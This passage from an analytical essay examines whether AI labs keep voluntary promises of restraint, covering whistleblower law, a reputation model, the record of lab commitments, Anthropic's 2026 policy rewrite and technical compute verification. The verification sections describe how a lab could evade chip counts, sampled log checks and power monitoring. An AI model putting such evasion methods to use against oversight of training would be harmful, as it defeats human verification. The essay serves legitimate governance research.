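Senator Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill was still in committee in June 2026, more than a year after he introduced it (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described this as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Neither version appears to have become law.

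### When a false statement changes the answer

An employee has much better protection if the lab lies about keeping its promise. Suppose a lab secretly cuts its 14-day wait to four days, then announces that it waited 14. Cutting the wait may have been lawful, but the announcement could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe the announcement violated the ban could report it to the attorney general with legal protection. The lab might argue that the wait had little to do with catastrophic risk, or rely on the law's good-faith exception.

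US federal securities law forbids a company to deceive investors about facts that would matter to their decisions. A company may commit fraud if it makes a promise it does not intend to keep, or tells investors it is keeping a promise when it is not, but abandoning a promise is not fraud in itself. Anthropic's share price rose 8% on the news of its waiting period, which would help an employee argue that investors cared about the wait.

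The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects against retaliation for anyone who reports such a deception to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to block these reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud to a superior. This law now covers staff at Anthropic, but probably not yet at OpenAI, which has not sold shares to the public.

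These rules give outsiders a reason to ask a lab for a dated, written statement that it kept each promise. If a lab stops mentioning a promise, its employees have little to report, but if it signs a false statement, an employee who knows the truth can report a probable violation of the law.

### The record since 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the agreements. Before then, an outsider who heard no criticism from former OpenAI staff could not have known how much of that silence was due to the threat of losing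 equity.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to create anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. SB 53 partly meets the request for anonymous channels but does not protect employees who go public in those circumstances.

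Outsiders still know little about how labs handle internal reports. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since required large labs to have an internal reporting process and to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their policies. Even a published policy would not show how often employees use it or what happens to them afterwards.

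Some people who have spoken up since 2024 have lost their jobs, though the reasons are disputed. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. The suspicion of retaliation can therefore make employees less willing to speak up, even if it is wrong.

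Far more employees have been willing to speak as a group. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement lab employees published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, it had more than 1,300 signatures. The statement is good evidence that concern is widespread inside the labs, but it does not accuse any lab of breaking a promise. It was also fairly safe to sign, since OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list from the day of publication. Some may value their privacy, but others probably expected trouble at work. An employee who accuses a lab of a specific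 breach has more reason to expect trouble.

Coxon's resignation was a general warning and did not point to a particular broken commitment. The emails about testing at OpenAI are more specific, but they concern neglected security, not a secretly broken pause. The pacing promises are only a few months old, so the lack of a whistleblower so far is only weak evidence that labs are keeping them.

### Leaks, grievances and partial accounts

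Labs reasonably worry that whistleblowers will leak trade secrets, but confidential channels reduce this risk. Under SB 53, the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing an employee's report to other parts of government, and the EU's AI Office encrypts reports and restricts who may read them. Reports about restraint also need less sensitive material than most. An employee can show that a lab ended a waiting period early by giving a few dates and a description of the job, without revealing how the model was made.

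An employee with a grievance may also exaggerate or invent a breach. SB 53 protects reports that an employee has reasonable cause to believe, even if the employee holds a grudge, but it doesn't protect employees from dismissal for unrelated misconduct. Outsiders have good reason to ask for documents when a grudge is possible, but an authentic log is equally informative regardless of the employee's motive.

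Incomplete accounts are harder to check. An engineer who sees a new model in use on the tenth day may not know that the lab had exempted the job as a security repair. Someone who picks five emails out of 5,000 can make an ordinary disagreement look like a cover-up. The EU's tool lets officials send follow-up questions to an anonymous whistleblower, but they may still need the lab's records to find out what the account omits.

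Embedded evaluators could help, because an employee could tell them which log to read and they could check whether the account was complete. However, SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the lab, and it does not list outside evaluators. An employee who tips off an evaluator may therefore be taking a legal risk. A lab that wants its evaluators to be credible could promise not to punish staff for speaking to them. If the lab put that promise in its safety framework, California law would require it to keep the promise.

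## Whether reputation keeps a lab to its word

Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators can expose a broken promise, but exposure deters a lab only if the lab loses something as a result. Courts will rarely penalize the lab, because most promises of restraint are voluntary, so the loss has to come from customers, recruits, investors, regulators and rivals who treat the lab worse once they stop believing it.

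### When future trust is worth more than cheating

In 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when reputation is enough to keep a firm honest. They imagined a firm whose buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. The firm could secretly cut quality and keep the savings, but buyers who found out would never return. It stays honest if it earns a premium on honest sales and the future premiums are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. A firm that barely covers its costs cheats because it has no premium to lose.

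Applying this to a lab takes four quantities:

- g is what the lab gains, once, by breaking its promise.
- q is the detection probability, the chance that the breach becomes known outside the lab.
- L is what the lab loses in every later year if outsiders detect the breach.
- δ (delta) is the weight of next year's money against this year's. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today.

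If the loss starts a year after the breach and never ends, it is worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). The promise holds if:

g ≤ q · δL / (1 − δ)

Suppose g is 10 and L is 2, in any unit of money. At δ = 0.9, the future losses are worth 18, so the lab keeps its word only if q is at least 10/18, or about 0.56. At δ = 0.8, they are worth only 8, and the lab cheats even if it is certain to be caught. When detection is certain, the lab keeps its word only if δ is at least about 0.83. These numbers are invented, but they show that better monitoring cannot make a sufficiently impatient lab keep its promise.

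A race makes labs impatient. If a lab would otherwise use a δ of 0.95 but sees a 15% chance each year that a rival will settle the race for good, its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is too low to sustain the promise in the example. A race also raises g, because a secret month of extra training is worth more when competitors are only weeks behind. If g doubles to 20, the promise fails at δ = 0.9 even if detection is perfect.

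The size of L is harder to guess. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a seller who cheats because they received the bad product themselves. If a lab breaks a promise to slow down, its customers get a better model sooner, and the extra danger falls on everybody. Customers who don't care about restraint have little reason to leave when it ends, and those who do may find that no competitor has a better record. If L falls from 2 to 1, the promise again fails at δ = 0.9, even if a breach is certain to be detected. A company that has built its name on safety, as Anthropic has, presumably has a larger L than one that never claimed to be careful.

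The formula also assumes that the future has no known end. David Kreps and Robert Wilson studied the opposite case in 1982. In the last round of a game there is no future trust to protect, so an opportunist cheats. Everyone can foresee this, which makes good behaviour pointless in the round before, and the same reasoning leads all the way back to the start. Kreps and Wilson showed that a little doubt rescues reputation for most of the game. If others see even a small chance that a player is of a committed type, an opportunist gains by imitating that type until the end is near. (Their example was a chain of shops with a reputation for fighting off new competitors, but the logic also applies to promises.)

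If a lab believes that the AI race has a finish line, it could keep its promises for years and break them shortly before the finish, when its models are most dangerous. A good early record would then be weak evidence of how the lab will behave in that period.

A lab can also rewrite its promise openly. Outsiders will certainly notice, but they may punish this less than a secret breach. If the lab loses 0.5 a year for rewriting instead of 2, its total loss at δ = 0.9 is 4.5, well below the gain of 10. So a lab that would never risk a secret breach might still drop a promise once keeping it became burdensome.

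### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei believes reputation is a much stronger force than this suggests. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces then push its rivals to adopt it. His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. He compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many scattered decisions.

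Amodei offers this as his own experience, without figures. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that it can mislead rival labs. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, so a rival may overestimate how much recruits care about them. The rival might still improve its own practices as a result, but only until it found out how many good candidates would have joined it anyway.

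The safety framework is the best-documented test of the theory. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies also installed filters against questions about biological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union then built the idea into their rules. Rivals and governments clearly copied the practice, although many of the companies had a second reason to publish a framework, since they had promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

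*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the SaferAI study, gave Anthropic's framework 34% and the median company's 18%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, and the median company scored zero. Rivals seem to have copied the idea of a framework more readily than the parts that would constrain them. The same thing happened this autumn, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators within a day but later agreed to much narrower access.

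Amodei concedes a tension in his theory, because a leading company has more influence on others' practices but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's rivals therefore follow it towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the improvement doesn't justify the faster race, particularly since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

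When one lab weakens its commitments, rivals can also follow. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let all of them weaken their standards together. When Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other labs would use this as an excuse to loosen theirs without adding any of the new disclosures that Anthropic had included.

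### The record of promises

Critics of the labs often lump together three kinds of disappointment. A lab breaks its word when it acts against a promise that is still in force, which is evidence about its honesty. If it openly changes the promise before acting, outsiders learn mainly how long its promises last. If no record could show that a promise was broken, they learn little about whether the lab keeps its word.

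| Promise | What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: eight commitments, eventually from 16 companies | Public evidence for 53% of indicators on average | Often too vague to score |
| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | 12 of 20 signatories had one by late 2025 | Broken by the other eight |
| Seoul, 2024: hold back a model if its risks pass the company's own thresholds | Companies defined the thresholds loosely | Too vague to score |
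| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its computing power for alignment | Insiders said the team received far less | Probably broken |
| Several companies: report on important new models | Some reports came weeks after release | Broken or disputed |
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger safeguards once models pass a threshold | In place in May 2025 | Kept, after a late change to the standard |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped in February 2026 | Rewritten openly |

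The White House commitments have received the most systematic scoring. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications through 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

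A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company may have kept its word in private. With that caveat, the pattern is roughly what the reputation model predicts. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave non-public information to the government. Protection of model weights, which customers rarely see, averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The study's results section puts the average at 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no full marks it cannot exceed 21%.)

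The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored an average of 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Most of the members are famous and have a lot of reputation at stake, but they also have more staff to write the documents on which the scores depend.

Vague wording made many of the scores debatable. For example, the companies promised to protect children, and Meta received the point for working with a child-safety organisation, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, but they question whether such broad commitments are meaningful. None of the eight commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI, so even a perfect score would not directly measure pacing.

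The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closer to restraint. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and anyone could check whether they had. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company chose its own thresholds, and most left them vague. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies later weakened their commitments without listing the changes or explaining them, so outsiders could not tell an improvement from a retreat.

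OpenAI's promise on alignment was much more precise. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team responsible, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI could argue that the four years do not end until July 2027, or that safety work elsewhere in the company counts. Only OpenAI knew how much computing power the 20% was measured against, and it had not agreed to let anyone check its records.

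Disputes over late documentation are mostly about definitions. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card the following month. In each case, the people who relied on the promise probably assumed that it covered every release. Even a few weeks' delay matters because a customer who waits for the safety report will fall behind competitors who don't, and by the time it appears hardly anyone will reconsider using the model.

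Anthropic kept at least one demanding promise. Its policy required stronger safeguards once the company could no longer rule out that a model would help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It activated those safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that the model had crossed that line. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work mainly on the policy, wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) in a personal capacity. He believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Dozens of decisions across many teams had to go the same way, and the written requirement gave everyone the same goal.

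But Anthropic also changed the security part of the standard that same month. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from 14 May 2025 the company no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not depend on such insiders. This may well be right, but a standard constrains a company less than it appears to if it changes just before the company has to meet it.

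### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy. Since 2023 it had said that it would pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The new version divides the old requirements into measures that Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the entire industry. The measures include keeping the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Defences that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause training or delay a release if it lacks them.

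Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, such as a level of security that a report by the research institute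 RAND described as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on recent events and thinks the original design was flawed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and the company could have the required security in place by then only if it paused, possibly for several years, or accepted restrictions with much the same effect. He did not think Anthropic should do this alone. A company in that position also has a reason not to admit that it has reached a threshold. He would therefore rather have flexible goals that a company is embarrassed to miss than rigid rules that it will try to satisfy on paper.

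This argument has force, but it is hard to reconcile with the reputation model. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits instead of treating any change as dishonourable. If they did, a lab could rewrite a promise with almost no damage to its reputation, and outsiders would have little reason to rely on the promise. Embarrassment also works only while the goal stays the same. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May, and another took effect in July. Frequent revision doesn't mean the policy is steadily weakening, but anyone relying on a particular sentence has to keep checking that it is still there.

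Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what the promise was. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had always contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The policy's second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. On the text alone, Anthropic openly rewrote the policy before the condition for a pause had arisen, and published the changes with its reasons.

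Many people had understood the policy as a stronger commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had once rebuked a sceptic, insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. Mowshowitz concludes that the company broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support it or work there. He adds that this had happened before: employees used to assure outsiders that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and after it did, outsiders were told that nobody had ever promised this.

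Each reading seems right about a different kind of promise. Anthropic's written promise was conditional, and the company changed it openly. Employees made firmer promises in speech, some of which were not kept. An outsider should therefore give very little weight to what a lab's employees say the lab would do, however sincere they are, unless the same commitment appears in writing without an exception broad enough to cancel it.

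The episode damaged some people's trust more than others'. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and came to prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but writes that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". He has more hope for a lab that takes a stand that hurts its own interests now than for one that promises to do so later, and cites Anthropic's refusal to back down in a dispute with the US Department of War.

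Some conditional promises remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads by a significant margin with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as long as necessary to match them. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it warns in the policy that it will often not know enough. Better verification between labs could supply the evidence that brings a promise into force, as well as expose broken promises.

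### The November statement

The most public attack on Anthropic's reputation came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and uses its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists among the signatories the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the dangers of AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24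 November, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A few signatories have founded AI companies, so not all are disinterested.

The Center said that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is accurate, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" poorly describes the February change, because the company announced it in a long post and newspapers covered it widely.

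Amodei gave the company's general answer to such criticism in an interview with CNBC on the day the shares began trading. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared recent progress to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and said that Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90 and spend the rest of the surplus on building its models properly. By that comparison, Anthropic is still moving faster than before. In his essay at the end of the month, he also said that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In both replies he described the company's intentions and did not dispute that it had withdrawn a promise.

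Investors showed no obvious concern. The shares were offered at $83 and closed their first day at just over $97, a gain of 17%. That is close to the long-run American average for first-day gains, which the economist Jay Ritter puts at just under 20%. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

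The statement might have lowered the offer price, which would not show up in the first day's gain. The company went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, recalls that people had once expected $2 trillion. But there were larger reasons for the shortfall, including a scandal that had just forced out the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and growing worries about the debts behind new data centres. The statement also contained nothing new to a careful investor. Its failure to move the price is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to proof of a secret breach.

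The share sale is better evidence of how much a lab loses by rewriting a promise. Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history nine months after it dropped its pause commitment in February. It might have raised even more had it kept the commitment, which nobody can check, but any lasting damage among investors was too small to see. Recruits and regulators may have reacted differently, and there are no good figures for either. Coxon's resignation in September is one sign that some employees act on such concerns.

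### Nuclear reactors and chemical plants

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, and the results have varied widely. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

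INPO's chief executive told the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that in the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant ran at about 63% of its capacity and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it ran at about 91%, and most plants went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. These figures cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American plant was a member and the government tightened its own rules in the same period.

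The chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, four years after a leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to adopt codes of good practice. For more than a decade, however, the association did not require outside checks that members followed the codes, and it did not expel members for poor performance.

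Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known evaluation of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in 2000. They used official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms, and adjusted for each facility's size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme, and there was some evidence that members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used data up to 2001 and a method meant to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, during a period when pollution across all the plants in their sample fell by about 4% a year. Membership may have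 protected firms by giving them a reputation for responsibility whether or not they changed anything.

In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why nuclear operators behaved differently. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country, so each company had a strong interest in the others' safety. Most of them were also regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost nothing by sharing what they knew.

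INPO's peer pressure still depended on the government's power to close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had complained about poor management for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the top executives soon left.

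Karpf argues that monitors without a government behind them fall under the industry's influence, and doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent when labs pay their own engineers several times as much. A skilled evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fifth of an engineer's salary will eventually apply for a job there. But close ties do not always ruin an inspection, since INPO borrows many of its inspectors from the companies it inspects. Such ties may be much less harmful when a regulator can close the plant, which would partly support Karpf's view.

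AI labs share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since a catastrophe at one could bring harsh regulation for all. In most other respects they are more like the chemical firms. They compete fiercely for customers and staff, their safety records are hard to compare, and no American regulator can order a lab to stop training because it is poorly managed. Labs could fairly easily copy the voluntary part of INPO's system, in which plants are regularly inspected to a common standard and rival chief executives see the grades. Without the penalties, though, the scheme could fail as Responsible Care did.

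The reputation model can be used to estimate the penalty needed. Suppose a lab caught breaking its promise must also pay a sum F at once, perhaps from a deposit held by an insurer. The promise then holds if g ≤ q · (F + δL/(1 − δ)). For the impatient lab (δ = 0.8), with q = 70% and the earlier values of g and L, F must be at least 6.3, or nearly two-thirds of what the lab would gain by cheating. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be enough only if breaking the promise were worth no more than about $1.6 million.

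## Technical checks that rival labs could accept

A penalty deters a lab only if somebody can detect the breach, and a lab's rivals have the strongest reason to look. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But no lab will let a competitor read its job logs. A check between rivals therefore has to establish one fact about a lab's chip use, such as that its training runs in March stayed within an agreed amount of computing, and reveal almost nothing else.

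The lab employees who signed July's statement on pacing wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). Researchers have proposed several such tools and built early versions of some.

### Counting and locating chips

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make them. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors track these chips from the factory to their destruction. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit a random sample to check that the chips are where the owners say. A chip could also prove its rough location remotely by using a secret key to sign a reply to a nearby server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that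 arrives within one millisecond of the server's request must come from within about 100 kilometres.

Counting a lab's chips gives an upper bound on how much computing it could do, but does not show what the chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement must also specify which types of chip to track and how much computing makes a violation possible. A lab could try to evade the count by buying chips through a front company, reporting working chips as destroyed, or using chips sold before the tracking began. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, their cloud suppliers would have to take part too.

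### Sealed logs inside the chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find out what the chips have been training:

1. From time to time, each chip's built-in software computes a hash of the model weights in its memory and stores it where the lab cannot alter it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. It changes completely if any part of the data changes, and nobody can work out the data from it.
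2. The lab keeps a full record of every training run, including the code, the data and the checkpoints.
3. An inspector reads the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the lab has to show which recorded run produced each one.

A hash that matches no recorded training run would suggest hidden training. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the models, and a large run is hard to conceal because it leaves hashes on thousands of chips.

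The scheme fails if the lab can tamper with the chips' software or disguise the weights so that the software does not recognise them. Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about current chips because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually cannot repair such hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

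Some newer chips offer confidential computing, in which the chip runs an approved program in a sealed environment and signs the result. In principle, a lab could use this to prove, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below a computing limit. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the current technology is better suited to small checks on a single chip than to a full frontier training run.

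### Re-running samples of a training run

A lab could invent its record of a training run, so an inspector needs a way to test it. The lab first hands over hashes of its checkpoints, which prevents it from changing the record later. The inspector then picks segments of the run at random. For each one, a trusted computer loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

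To protect the lab's secrets, Baker and colleagues suggest running the check in a small computing cluster that both sides secure. The inspector supplies and operates the machines, and the lab loads its weights and data onto them. The lab also controls everything that leaves the room, so that only the verdict is released.

The calculation is the same as for an auditor who picks chip-hours at random. If a fraction f of the logged segments is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

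chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 5% and k = 60, the chance of finding a false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This hardly depends on the length of the log, so in a run of 10,000 equal segments, the inspector needs to repeat only 0.6% of the training. More checks are needed when fewer segments are false. With f = 1%, 60 checks have only a 45% chance of finding a false segment, and it takes 299 to reach 95%.

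The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every false segment it checks. But chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, so the inspector has to allow a small margin of error, and a forger can try to keep false results within that margin. If the inspector recognised a false segment only half the time, the chance of detection in the first example would fall from 95% to 78%. Baker and colleagues warn that a lab might fabricate results, and that catching this requires further tests.

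Sampling from the log cannot detect computing that the lab never logged. Suppose a lab truthfully records everything it does on 80,000 chips and secretly trains another model on 20,000 more. None of the logged segments is false, so f is 0 and the chance of detection is 1 − 1^k = 0, even if the inspector re-runs the whole log. An honest lab would also pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass should not change anyone's belief about hidden chips. The same is true of unlogged work on declared chips. Inspectors need evidence from outside the log to detect either.

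### Traffic and power

Machines that train a model together usually work in step and repeatedly exchange large updates. When machines serve users, requests arrive irregularly, and separate groups of chips can answer them independently. An inspector who measures the traffic between machines, or their electricity use, might therefore distinguish training from serving without reading the data.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in work that the operator had declared as serving models to users. The best evasion method escaped detection in about one in seven runs after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to train the model equally well.

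Measuring hidden computing is much harder than noticing an ordinary training run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computing that power readings could fail to rule out if the operator was trying to cheat. With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, this upper limit was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings gave almost no assurance. One deceptive schedule could hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work. By the same arithmetic as in the audit example, 5.9% of capacity at a lab with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could still perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a month, six times the EU's notification threshold.

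Reinforcement learning, the type of training that OpenAI paused in August, may also be hard to detect with meters. During this training, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. A lab could also train on separate groups of machines that exchange updates only occasionally, which would weaken the usual pattern.

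A different approach is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes this traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The lab receives a copy of the outgoing signal through a passive splitter in the optical fibre, so it can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. Later, the inspector chooses some of the hashes, and the lab sends the data behind them to a sealed facility that re-runs the work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding one.

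This device is meant to stop a lab from getting the results of forbidden training out of the building unnoticed. It would not prevent the training itself, and guards would also have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues' proposal does not cover undeclared data centres.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Verifiable inference means proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. The lab publishes a hash of the model's weights, then provides evidence linking each answer to that hash. Anyone can check the link without seeing the weights.

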